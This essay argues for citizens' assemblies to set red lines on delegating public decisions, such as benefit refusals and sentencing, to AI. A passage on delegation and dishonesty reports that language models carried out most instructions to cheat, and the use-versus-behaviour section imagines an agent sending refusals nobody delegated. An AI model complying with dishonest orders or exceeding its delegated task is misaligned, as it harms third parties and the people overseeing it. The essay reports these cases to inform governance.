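# How the Public Can Set Red Lines for Delegating Decisions to AI

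## What it means to delegate a decision and to draw a red line

A delegation red line is a rule that forbids machines to make a certain kind of decision, even if they would make it well. Delegation here means letting a technical system decide something that a person or public body would otherwise decide. Public bodies have delegated routine decisions this way for decades, and AI has widened the range of decisions they could hand over. A few red lines already exist. French law, for example, has barred courts since 1978 from basing certain judgments on a computer-made profile of the person concerned. There is less agreement on who should draw further lines and how. One proposal is for organisers to pick ordinary residents by lot and have them study the question before voting on it.

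### Degrees of delegation

When an agency refuses someone's application for a welfare benefit, an official may have done all the work behind that decision, or a machine may have done some or all of it.

| Degree | What the machine does | What the official does |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Gathers the applicant's records and displays them | Weighs the case and decides |
| Ranks | Puts the applications in order, say by need or by likelihood of error | Decides each case, in the machine's order |
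| Recommends | Proposes a refusal | Accepts the proposal or departs from it |
| Decides unless someone objects | Issues a refusal that takes effect if nobody steps in | Acts only on an objection |
| Decides alone | Refuses and notifies the applicant | Nothing, unless the applicant appeals |

The bottom two rows are ordinary administration in parts of northern Europe. Kela, Finland's benefits agency, automatically denies social assistance to applicants who have not sent in their bank statements, provided nothing else in the case prevents automatic processing. It also issues proposed decisions on student aid that become final if the student does not ask for a review, so there the person who has to object is the student. None of this involves AI in the current sense. Kela uses no rules derived from machine learning or statistical modelling, and it automates only matters it regards as indisputable.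 (That the statements are missing may well be indisputable. Why they are missing is another matter.)

Roehl and Crompvoets (2025) studied four areas of Danish administration in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*. In three of them, including illness benefits, systems made 70 to 80 percent of the decisions with no official involved. In the fourth, getting people back to work after long illness, the system only compiled data and suggested the next procedural step. Officials handled every case and often spoke with the people concerned.

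Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) stops higher up the table, at least for AI. DWP's *Personal information charter* says the department does not use AI "to replace human judgement to determine or deny a payment". Similarly, a minister's answer of January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), says the department automates some decisions but does not use AI to automate decisions about access to its services. The law would allow more, because Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 permits computers to make benefit decisions and presumes that a human is responsible for them, as the barristers' magazine Counsel explains. The department's limit is therefore a policy, and a later minister could probably drop it without new legislation.

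It is harder to tell how the limit works in practice. Big Issue reported on a DWP tool that takes the health condition a claimant enters for a sickness benefit and finds the closest match on a central list, reportedly with 87 percent accuracy. A human agent then reviews the case and makes the final decision. Whether the tool informs or recommends depends on what the agent does with the match.

In the middle of the table, a ranking or a recommendation can become a decision without any change to the software. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, describes Togo's Novissi programme, which ranked households from mobile-phone data in order to reach the poorest 29 percent. Once such a ranking has a cut-off, everyone below it has been refused. Nowak's own model, which ranks households for humanitarian aid and has so far been trained only on a synthetic population, has a stricter rule. It may build a queue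 for human review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". This is a clear, small-scale example of a red line on delegation. But if the money runs out before the reviewers reach the end of the queue, the last households get nothing even though no person has rejected them.

Recommendations can gradually become decisions in a similar way. Engineers have long graded automation by how much it leaves to people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. More recently, Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) set out five levels for AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with many steps), each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. Feng and colleagues list preventing "meaningless approvals"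 at the approver level as an open problem. This problem matters under Finnish law, where a decision counts as automated if no natural person has reviewed and approved it, according to Työmarkkinatori's *Instructions and support*. If a glance counts as a review, an agency can avoid having its decisions classed as automated while changing very little. Whoever draws a red line therefore has to settle which rows of the table it covers and what an official must do before a decision counts as the official's own.

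Delegating a task also gradually changes the people who delegate it, because people and technical systems shape each other's conduct. This is called technosocial interaction. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made the point for engineers in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, writing that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. An official who approves proposals all day does a different job from one who reads files, and may in time lose the skill to read them well. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) included this concern in a survey experiment on welfare claims. In one scenario, trained officials processed the claims with some inconsistency. In another, an AI system applied the criteria uniformly. A further version used the same AI system, but the agency lacked enough human expertise of its own and was "at the mercy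 of the AI system" even when the system erred or someone could manipulate it. Checking refusals one at a time would not reveal this dependence, since every refusal might be correct.

### What makes a limit a red line

A red line is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever the expected benefit. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil-society article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions". Several other instruments can be mistaken for red lines.

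A risk threshold is a level of danger that requires a response. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to identify thresholds that advanced AI systems must not cross "without effective mitigation". This limit is conditional, because a developer who mitigates well enough may carry on. A licence is also conditional, because an authority grants it in advance to applicants who meet its requirements. An agency might earn a licence to automate refusals by demonstrating a low error rate, but a red line against automating them would apply whatever the error rate.

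Another approach is to decide case by case, weighing speed, cost, accuracy and the applicant's interests each time a new system comes up. This is the most flexible approach, and it reopens the question whenever the technology improves. A red line settles the matter, but it can harm applicants. If a machine would wrongly turn away fewer people than officials do, a ban on machine refusals leaves some eligible people without money they would otherwise have received. Anyone who supports such a ban has to accept that harm openly or argue that what the ban protects is worth more.

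The EU's AI Act draws red lines against some uses of AI, including public social scoring, and regulates others without banning them. As Nowak points out, it classes systems that evaluate eligibility for public assistance as high-risk. A system that refuses someone a benefit is therefore regulated rather than banned, with duties such as effective human oversight.

### Limits on use and limits on behaviour

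Much of the current discussion of AI red lines concerns the uses and behaviours of AI rather than delegation. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a 2025 article to which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight others contributed, separates unacceptable uses of AI from unacceptable behaviours of AI systems. A limit on use applies to people. For example, the EU's restrictions on AI video surveillance limit what the police and others may do with the technology, even when it works properly. A limit on behaviour applies to the system, whatever its user wants. An AI agent must not watch people through their webcams, for instance, even if doing so would help with a legitimate request. Authorities usually enforce limits on use through penalties after a violation, but for behaviour they may also set design requirements and demand evidence of safety before anyone deploys the system.

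Delegation red lines belong mainly to the limits on use. If a country forbids machines to refuse benefits, an agency that lets a machine do so breaks the rule even if every refusal is right. Two of the prohibitions listed in the article on the OECD site, on lethal autonomous weapons and on running critical infrastructure without human oversight, are delegation red lines, though the article doesn't call them that. The same list's ban on AI-generated child abuse material is not a delegation red line, because nobody is handing over a decision.

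Limits on use and limits on behaviour can overlap. An agency might tell an AI agent to clear a backlog of applications, meaning that it should sort them, and find that it has started sending out refusals, which no one decided to delegate. A behavioural limit requiring the agent to stop and ask before any refusal would then back up the limit on use.

The World Economic Forum article also says that a red line would ideally be clear, forbid something obviously unacceptable, and hold across places and times. A ban on machines refusing benefits could perhaps be made clear with careful drafting, but it plainly fails the other two tests at present. Machines in Finland refuse benefits every day, within limits and under the law, while Britain says it does not use AI to do so, and reasonable people could defend either country's approach. Officials can more or less assume that the public supports a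 ban on helping to build biological weapons, but they would have to find out whether it supports most red lines on delegation.

### Why the question goes to the public

Experts can answer a good part of the question, as Nowak's review of aid targeting shows. In its rural evaluation, Togo's Novissi system missed 53 percent of the households it should have reached. The geographic methods available to the government would have missed between 55 and 67 percent, so Novissi did slightly better than the available alternatives. A fully calibrated means test based on household characteristics would have missed about 37 percent, but it needed a social registry that Togo did not have. Across 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries, none missed less than 44 percent.

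Even if everyone accepts these numbers, people must still decide whether missing a poor household is worse than paying one that is less poor, and by how much. They must also decide whether a family should ever be turned down by a process in which there is nobody to ask why. Better measurement will not settle either question. Nowak likewise writes of the model's own design that splitting an allocation judgment into criteria is a normative choice, and that data on what people prefer include no correct answers against which to check the result.

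Braun (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that debate has focused on improving automated decisions and neglected when, why and how to delegate them. Braun draws on the study of principals and agents, in which an agent acts on a principal's behalf, as a company's managers do for its owners. A principal can know that an agent is competent without knowing whether the agent will represent the principal's interests. For public decisions, the principal is ultimately the public, so delegation is a political matter as well as a technical one.

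Administrative law in many countries contains what Roehl and Crompvoets call an obligation of non-delegation, under which an authority cannot pass its responsibility to a software supplier or escape it by pleading that "the computer says no". The Danish illness-benefit system operates under this obligation and still settles most cases with no official involved, so an agency can be accountable for a decision that no person in it has considered. Whether this is enough accountability, and for which decisions, is again the value question.

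A parliament can settle the matter by itself, and parliaments have done so. The argument for going further is that the agencies proposing to automate stand to save money by it, and that opinion polls mostly collect views people held before they had seen an error rate. A citizens' assembly, a group of residents who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations, is meant to deal with both problems. Smaller assemblies are called citizens' juries. Members are chosen by lot, which is called sortition, and organisers usually adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population. Experts still serve as witnesses, but they no longer have the final say on how much the errors should matter.

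### Earlier rules and earlier panels

Both the rule and the lay panel are older than the present wave of AI. The French parliament adopted its data protection law in December 1977, a year after the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had argued that computers ought not to make some decisions even if they can. Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), forbids courts to use an automated profile of a person as any part of the basis for a decision that involves judging human conduct. Administrative and private decisions that involve such a judgment may use a profile, but not as their only basis. In the terms of the table above, a court may not use even a machine's recommendation of this kind, while a benefits office may if something else also supports the decision. Article 3 adds a right to know and to contest the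 information and reasoning used in the processing. Article 2 is narrow in scope, since a refusal over missing bank statements, for example, involves no profile and would presumably fall outside it.

The rule for courts has lasted. A government reply published by the Assemblée nationale cites it as Article 10 of the amended law. By December 2019 it had become Article 47, and a ministerial answer reproduced in *Place des algorithmes dans le secteur juridique* (2022) described it as the main guarantee against wholly algorithmic justice. The same answer also raised accuracy, noting that one experiment involving European court rulings had not brought its error rate below 20 percent, which was too high for a tool that assists decisions. A better tool would remove that objection, but the prohibition does not depend on accuracy, which is much of what distinguishes a red line from a judgment about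 current technology.

The panels come from Denmark. In the mid-1980s the government set up the Danish Board of Technology to assess how new technologies would affect Danish society. The board developed the consensus conference, in which lay citizens chosen by lot met for a few days, deliberated with the help of experts and wrote recommendations. According to Participedia, more than 20 took place between 1987 and 2011, when the government dissolved the board. Marris and Joly write that the first dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture, which was still at an early stage. Parliament afterwards decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme. Later panels took up subjects closer to the individual patient. The Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995) records the conclusions of a panel that met when doctors had been testing gene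 therapy on people for only five years.

Recent appeals for AI red lines, including the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, have come largely from scientists, public figures and organisations. Combining a French kind of rule with a Danish kind of procedure takes several steps, roughly in this order. Someone has to give reasons for keeping a decision in human hands that would hold even if the machine were very capable. A commissioner, the body that convenes the assembly and promises it a response, sets the question and has the members drawn by lot. The members work out how they want to live and work back from that to what must stay off limits. They deliberate and vote, with the findings of earlier assemblies and surveys available for comparison. Drafters then word the line so that a caseworker or a judge can apply it, and a legislature or an agency gives it force. Some years later,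 someone has to check whether the line is still in the right place.

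## Reasons for keeping a decision in human hands

A red line does not depend on a machine's error rate, so it needs a reason that would still apply if the machine were very good. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote one of the first chatbots in the 1960s, looked for such reasons in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes his claim that there are "some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans", however intelligent machines become.

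The AI researcher John McCarthy took the book to mean that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, replied that he had written no such thing and saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might attain. But he confirmed that one of the book's main points was that computers should not be programmed to do certain tasks.

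Five reasons for keeping a decision from AI come up repeatedly: respect for the person being judged, the need for someone to answer for the outcome, the risk of harm that is irreversible or repeated in every case, the need to preserve the public's power to remove those who govern it, and the loss of skills when people stop deciding. Each has to outweigh the downsides of a ban, which can be large.

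### What a ban can cost

When the police arrest someone in the United States, a judge decides whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends largely on whether the judge expects the defendant to come back to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' choices with those of a machine-learning model. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's policy digest of the paper, using the model's predictions to choose whom to detain could cut failures to appear by 24.7 percent and other crime by 11.1 percent without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could cut the number of people in jail by 42 percent with no rise in failures to appear.

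Suppose the judges in a county jail 1,000 defendants before trial. On these figures, letting a machine decide could reduce that number to 580 without causing more people to miss their court dates. A rule that only judges may decide therefore keeps 420 more people in jail for the sake of a principle. A similar rule for medical decisions might lead to deaths.

The figures come from a simulation on past cases. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate it. There is also some dispute about how well the tools in use perform. *Psychological AI* points out that COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of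 recidivism*, got nearly the same result when they repeated the original experiment, in which participants received immediate feedback on each answer. But the algorithms beat people in all three of the other datasets they examined, and the gap was especially large when participants got no immediate feedback. Judges seldom get such feedback, so the evidence overall favours machines for this narrow kind of prediction.

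Human decisions also vary from one official to the next, so an applicant's result can depend on who handles the case. Anyone who wants to keep such decisions in human hands has to be able to explain to the 420 people why doing so is worth it.

### Respect for the person judged

When an institution judges someone, it has a duty to treat them as a whole person, with a history and reasons that may matter in ways no one anticipated when designing the form. Only someone who lives a human life can do that. If both premises are true, a machine cannot properly judge a person even when its verdict is correct.

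Weizenbaum supports the second premise with a claim about upbringing. A computer learns about the world differently from the way a child does, so its intelligence will remain alien to human intelligence over a certain range of human affairs, however great it becomes. The case he and McCarthy argued over was psychotherapy. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that treatment by a machine would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects. (He offered this as a fear and gave no evidence from patients.)

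Human officials often fail the same test. Weizenbaum wrote that many surgeons come to see people as objects to cut and sew, and an official with sixty files to clear by Friday may read no more than the first page of each. A defendant might reasonably prefer an accurate machine to an inattentive judge. Weizenbaum answers that a surgeon needs some distance while operating but should keep some awareness of the patient as a whole person. Surgeons are capable of this, so patients can fairly blame those who stop trying.

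This answer works only for institutions that give their staff time to listen. If a judge just signs what the machine proposes, a ban on machine sentencing gains the defendant no respect and may still make sentencing less accurate. The argument is strongest for decisions that judge someone's conduct, which are the decisions covered by the prohibition in the French law of 1978. It has little force when an agency is checking whether a bank statement has arrived.

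### Someone must answer for the outcome

Someone harmed by a decision can demand an explanation, and sometimes a remedy, from a person who could have decided otherwise. A machine may produce an explanation, but nobody can punish or shame it, and it has no money to pay compensation, so a person has to be accountable for the decision.

In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) thought that the Pentagon's planning systems already violated this condition. Teams of programmers had patched them together over years and then left, so the systems had no real author, and "No human is any longer responsible" for what they produced. He contrasted this with his father's habit of settling arguments by saying "it is written", since he could at least read that text, imagine its author and disagree.

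Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) traces the idea to Andreas Matthias, who argued that when a machine learns from experience, its makers do not control what it does closely enough to be blamed for it.

A legislature can try to close the gap by making a person responsible, as British law does for benefit decisions. Danaher reports that the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. If Di Nucci is right, delegation never removes responsibility, and this reason does not support a ban.

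Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of Di Nucci's view because ministers were responsible for it throughout. The government began it in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients. According to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme took income over a longer period, such as a year, and spread it evenly. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for six months. Averaging would give her an income of $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. She would appear to have concealed $13,000 while on benefits, and would receive a demand for money she did not owe.

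By Christmas 2016 the scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the law journal LSJ. It continued until 2019 despite several inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero, and the prime minister apologised (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report*, 2024). The Australian Greens, a political party, state in *Robodebt* that the scheme affected 453,000 people and, citing the commission, that it cost the government a net $565 million.

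IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* notes that Robodebt was not technically AI. Better software would not have fixed it, because people had chosen the averaging. Di Nucci's view holds up in a formal sense. The Australian Government later said that ministers of the former government bore ultimate responsibility, and the commission recommended civil or criminal referrals for several people, though the Goulburn Post said the commission had not publicly identified them. But none of this would have helped the woman with the false debt in 2016. Even a tribunal that agreed with her could not stop the scheme. She needed someone who could look at her case, see that the sum was wrong and cancel the debt.

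That supports a right to reach a person with authority, a weaker requirement than a ban on automation. Caseworkers told to average incomes by hand would have produced the same false debts, though much more slowly. The commission recommended a clear path to review.

### What people ask machines to do

Having to answer for a decision also affects what people decide. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the basic task, participants watched ten die rolls in private and reported the results. They earned one US cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on, so they could gain by lying. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves and others instructed a machine to do it. The instructions differed in how openly participants had to ask for a lie.

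| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
| By giving the machine a rule for each die result | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second study let 801 participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. The dial allowed people to ask for profit without telling the machine to misreport.

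In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a language model. In the die task, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. In a tax game, where the tax went to the Red Cross, participants wanted machines to declare slightly less of their income (82.9 percent, against 85.0 percent for human agents). The agents differed much more in how often they complied. Humans carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models carried out about 95 percent in the die task and 60 percent in the tax game. Adding an explicit ban on the specific act to the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance most.

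The four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, so their compliance is weak evidence about current systems. The stakes were also tiny. But the dial result is about how people behave, and a better model would not obviously change it. A minister who tells a system to "reduce overpayments" without asking how is doing something similar to the people who set the dial.

### Relief from tragic choices

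Danaher argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes good. He starts from what he calls tragic choices, in which obligations conflict and the unmet obligation still applies. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, may believe she chose correctly and still feel that she failed the other patient. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by accepting responsibility and living with it, or by handing the choice to someone else.

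Handing a tragic choice to another person may only move the burden. Danaher's example is Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that others don't have to. Present-day machines feel no distress, so a machine could make the choice without anyone carrying the burden. But this works only if nobody looks for a person to blame afterwards, so Danaher wants to leave some responsibility gaps open. His conditions are that the choice is really tragic, the system is reliable, and open discussion comes before the handover.

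Some evidence from bail courts supports him. Albright (2024) compared cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50 percent in marginal cases. Albright interprets this as the recommendations protecting judges from blame. Everyone can see the judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a violent crime, but hardly anyone notices when a defendant is jailed needlessly, so fear of blame was apparently keeping some people in jail.

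Danaher's argument is weaker for the people the decision affects. He gives much weight to the doctor's distress and little to the dead patient's family, who may want someone to explain the decision. He even suggests that an opaque system may sometimes be preferable, because spelling out the trade-offs brings the burden back, but such a system would leave the family with nothing to contest.

The doctor can also be relieved without letting a machine decide. If a committee publishes a triage protocol in advance, she can follow it and truthfully say that the choice was not hers, and the committee can defend the protocol. Danaher considers drawing lots as an alternative and replies that some choices require weighing different considerations, but a protocol can set out how to weigh them.

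An official who wanted to avoid blame for an unpopular cut could also easily claim that it was a tragic choice, since Danaher thinks many public decisions about scarce resources are. He recognises this danger and relies on prior public discussion to contain it. The dial experiment suggests that the temptation would be common. Danaher makes a good case for sparing individual doctors and officials some of the blame, but a published rule can often do that whether a person or a machine applies it.

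### Harm that is irreversible or repeated

An appeal comes too late if the harm is irreversible, so any safeguard has to work before the decision takes effect. A person who can hesitate is one such safeguard. A program that makes a mistake will also repeat it in every similar case, perhaps before anyone notices, while officials' mistakes vary. In 1972, Weizenbaum gave the example of a programming error that had destroyed 117 weather balloons at once the year before. He warned that a similar error in a military system could launch nuclear missiles.

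Defenders of automation can reply that uniformity also makes mistakes easier to fix, because an engineer can correct a program everywhere in an afternoon, much faster than anyone could correct a thousand officials. They can also argue that if machines make fewer mistakes in total, they should make fewer irreversible ones.

A low average error rate can, however, hide the risk of a very large failure. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 5 percent of 100,000 eligible applicants each year, or 5,000 people. If the officials err independently, they will almost never all fail together. Now suppose a program makes no errors in most years but has a 1 in 25 chance, each year, of refusing all 100,000. Few governments would want that program, even though it would wrongly refuse fewer people on average, at 4,000 a year.

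An agency can reduce this danger by introducing a system gradually, auditing samples of its decisions or running several independent systems side by side. Officials do not always err independently either, since a bad instruction from head office can mislead all of them. So the argument from repetition mostly supports caution while a system is unproven. The argument from irreversible harm applies for longer, especially where nobody can test the system under real conditions.

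### Authority that voters can remove

Part of what justifies government coercion in a democracy is that the people subject to it can vote the government out. If a program decides how the state treats people, an election may replace the ministers without changing that treatment. Braun notes that political scientists make a similar complaint about legislatures, that delegating to the bureaucracy weakens electoral accountability and lets legislators shirk their responsibilities.

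The dispute over COMPAS shows that a program can contain a choice between definitions of fairness. As Danaher recounts, ProPublica reported in 2016 that the tool produced more false alarms for Black defendants than for white ones. In the debate that followed, researchers showed that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once.

Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 100 defendants. In group A, 50 will reoffend, and in group B, 20 will. The tool flags 50 people in A, of whom 40 reoffend, and 20 people in B, of whom 16 reoffend. In both groups, 80 percent of flags are correct and 80 percent of reoffenders are flagged. But among people who would not have reoffended, the tool wrongly flags 20 percent in A (10 of 50) and only 5 percent in B (4 of 80). Equalizing these false alarm rates would make the groups differ on one of the other two measures, unless the tool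 raised no false alarms. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* presents British models that outperform existing tools and then adjusts them to meet at least one definition of fairness. Someone has to choose which definition to use, and more accurate predictions would not settle that choice.

However, voters cannot remove most judges or civil servants either. Parliament can switch off a program by passing a law, while many constitutions deliberately make it hard to dismiss a judge. By this argument, using the program is more democratic, because it applies the rules that parliament wrote.

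This answer works well where parliament wrote the rule, but less well where the program contains a trade-off that no legislator considered. People also have to be able to switch a system off in practice. Weizenbaum observed that large systems can become impossible to change, because nobody understands them well enough to alter a part safely, and impossible to abandon, because too many people depend on them.

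Human officials also restrain a government between elections because they can refuse improper orders. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, most of the human agents who were told to cheat refused. Developers could build a machine that refuses such orders, but whoever wrote its grounds for refusal would then hold a share of public power, and voters would need some way to remove that person too.

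### Skill and judgment

People keep their judgment by using it, and a society needs people with judgment to check its AI systems, take over when those systems fail, and decide whether to keep delegating. If delegating decisions leaves too few such people, the society loses the ability to reconsider what it has delegated.

The legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger make a broader version of this argument in *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), where they say that technology can gradually train people to behave like simple machines. One of their examples is the online contract, which people learn to accept with a click because reading it would gain them nothing. This is sensible each time, but the repetition teaches people not to deliberate. Braun likewise warns that people could unlearn the ethical and political skills they need to control machines.

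People have given up many skills, such as doing long division by hand, without much regret. And if the machine really would spare 420 people from jail, it is hard to justify keeping them there so that judges stay in practice.

Institutions can limit the loss of skill by training people on past or simulated cases, or by leaving a share of real cases to officials. The risk of losing skill is therefore a reason to keep some decisions in human hands, but it does not determine which ones. The argument is strongest where people could lose the ability to tell a good decision from a bad one. For example, if judges could no longer recognise an unjust sentence, nobody could tell whether an AI sentencing system was working properly.

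### Four decisions tested

Better AI would most weaken the argument from repeated errors. It would weaken the argument from irreversible harm to the extent that people can verify the improvement. It would only partly help with answerability, because a machine might explain itself better but a person would still have to take the blame. The arguments from respect and public authority would remain, since neither depends on how often the machine is right. The argument from lost skill would grow stronger, because people are less likely to practise when the machine seldom needs correcting.

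The grades below are judgments, and a well-informed group of citizens might give different ones.

| Reason | Nuclear launch | Criminal sentencing | Benefit refusal | Organ allocation | If AI improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for the person judged | Weak: the decision judges no individual | Strong: the court judges conduct | Mixed: strong if honesty is in doubt, weak if a form is missing | Weak to moderate: the ranking compares need, not character | Unchanged |
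| Someone must answer | Strong | Strong | Strong, as in Robodebt | Moderate: those who set the formula can defend it | Partly weaker |
| Irreversible or repeated harm | Very strong | Strong: nobody can give back years in prison | Moderate: repayment is possible, but hardship may last | Strong: a patient passed over may die | Weaker, if tests can verify it |
| Removable public authority | Very strong | Strong | Moderate: parliament can write the rule | Strong for choosing the formula, weak for applying it | Unchanged |
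| Loss of skill | Moderate: commanders need judgment they rarely use | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Stronger |
| Cost of a ban | Hard to measure; perhaps a slower response | Possibly less accuracy and consistency | Delay and some wrongful refusals | Possibly lives | Probably higher |

Nuclear launch is the clearest case for a red line. Kleinberg and colleagues could test their model on past bail decisions with known outcomes, but there is no comparable record of nuclear launches, so nobody could show that a machine makes this decision better. Supporters of delegating it would have to argue that a machine decides faster, and a slower decision may be better in this case.

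A ban on using computers to rank patients for organ transplants looks hard to justify. A computer can apply a published formula to everyone on a waiting list more consistently than a committee could, and an error may lead to a patient's death. The reasons for human control apply mainly to choosing the formula, including how much weight to give to waiting time or expected survival. A red line could require people to make that choice while still allowing a computer to do the ranking.

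Whether to ban AI from refusing benefits depends partly on the reason for the refusal. There is little reason for a ban when a document is missing and the applicant can quickly reach someone with the power to reverse the decision. There is more reason for one when the agency thinks the applicant is lying, because that is closer to a criminal judgment.

Sentencing is the hardest of the four, because the reasons for a ban and its possible drawbacks are both substantial. Letting a machine predict reoffending while the judge chooses the sentence may not keep the decision in human hands. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides* that adding a recommendation changed judges' bail decisions even when the algorithm's prediction stayed the same.

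## Setting the question and choosing who deliberates

Other people might grade the four decisions above differently, and a citizens' assembly is one way to find out how the public would grade them after some study. But before the members meet, the commissioner decides what they will discuss, who will inform them and what will happen to their answer. A welfare ministry that wanted to automate benefit refusals could largely secure that outcome through these choices, without interfering in the discussion.

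### Broad and narrow questions

A commissioner could ask a question as broad as "How should AI be governed?" The 2025 citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland came close to this. Forty residents met for four days in November and chose their own issues, according to *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. They had eight clusters of issues after two days and cut these to five on the third, which left one day to draft and approve 20 proposals on subjects ranging from copyright to sports clubs. Delegation came up only in the preamble, where the members called for limits on autonomous decision-making by AI, but in terms too general for a caseworker to tell whether a machine may refuse an application.

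Opinion polls have the same weakness. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a poll in which 86 percent of Americans would support independent safety standards for AI even if these slowed its development. That result would not help a ministry decide who should judge a claim for sickness benefit. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, likewise writes that polls give only broad indicators of how people may evaluate different proposals.

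With a narrow question, such as "which welfare decisions must a person make?", members can spend all four days on one list. They can look at error rates for each kind of decision and hear from people who have made such decisions or been subject to them. But the ministry writes the list, and it could include refusals over missing documents while leaving out accusations of fraud, where the reasons for a human decision are much stronger. A broad question at least lets members raise topics the commissioner would rather avoid.

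A question that is partly fixed and partly open is probably best for setting a red line. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate received a long-term emissions target and worked out policies to meet it. A welfare ministry could similarly limit the question to welfare, publish a list of every decision it makes about claimants, and let the members add or remove items on the first day.

Only some decisions are worth an assembly. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the moral case for deciding something democratically is stronger when the decision harms or benefits third parties, when they cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense. Decisions to refuse someone welfare benefits meet all three conditions. Applicants cannot opt out, for example, because no other agency can take their claim. Scheduling a benefit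 office's staff meetings with software meets none of the conditions.

### Tasks that suit an assembly

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates several jobs that people tend to group together as AI governance. For example, if a benefits program suddenly starts refusing thousands of eligible people, someone has to find the fault. An assembly is a poor choice for that job because it meets over weeks or months, its members seldom have the specialised knowledge, and giving them the technical details might create new security risks.

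Someone also has to decide what to do that same day. An assembly is too slow for this as well, but it could have met a year earlier and set bounds on what officials may do in an emergency. For instance, it might have let them switch the program off at once but not stop payments to people already on benefits. After the crisis, an assembly could judge whether the ministry stayed within those bounds. Xiyue considers assemblies especially well suited to stating values and how much risk a society will bear for them, and sees reviewing officials' conduct afterward as the natural counterpart to that role.

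A delegation red line is a bound set in advance, so it falls on the right side of this division. The division is less tidy in practice, because some faults are easy to understand. Anyone shown one worked example of Robodebt's income averaging could have spotted the flaw. An assembly can therefore contribute more when the fault lies in a policy than when it is deep in the software.

### Whether "no limit" is an allowed answer

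The question "Which welfare decisions must a person make?" implies that there is at least one, so a member who would be happy for machines to make them all has no way to say so. A fairer version would be "Which welfare decisions, if any, must a person make, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes?" Without the last clause, members may vote for a ban simply because they think today's software is bad.

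Governments are more likely to ask how to use AI well, after deciding to use it, than to ask whether to use it at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) criticises US state leaders for skipping the question of whether to use AI and recommends that they start there. An assembly that may only choose among safeguards cannot set a red line, because it cannot decide against using AI.

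People who want strict limits also have a reason to allow "no limit" as an answer. If the members choose a limit when they could have rejected every one, the ministry will find it harder to dismiss the result as a product of the question.

### Who pays and who picks the experts

The EPFL AI Center helped organise the Swiss assembly, hosted it, and was one of its two funders, alongside the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. One of the center's professors gave the introductory talk on AI and spoke again the next day. The center worked with the University of Geneva and with Demoscan, an association that specialises in assemblies drawn by lot. Demoscan designed and facilitated the process. Two members of the national parliament and a speaker from an outside organisation, CH++, also took part.

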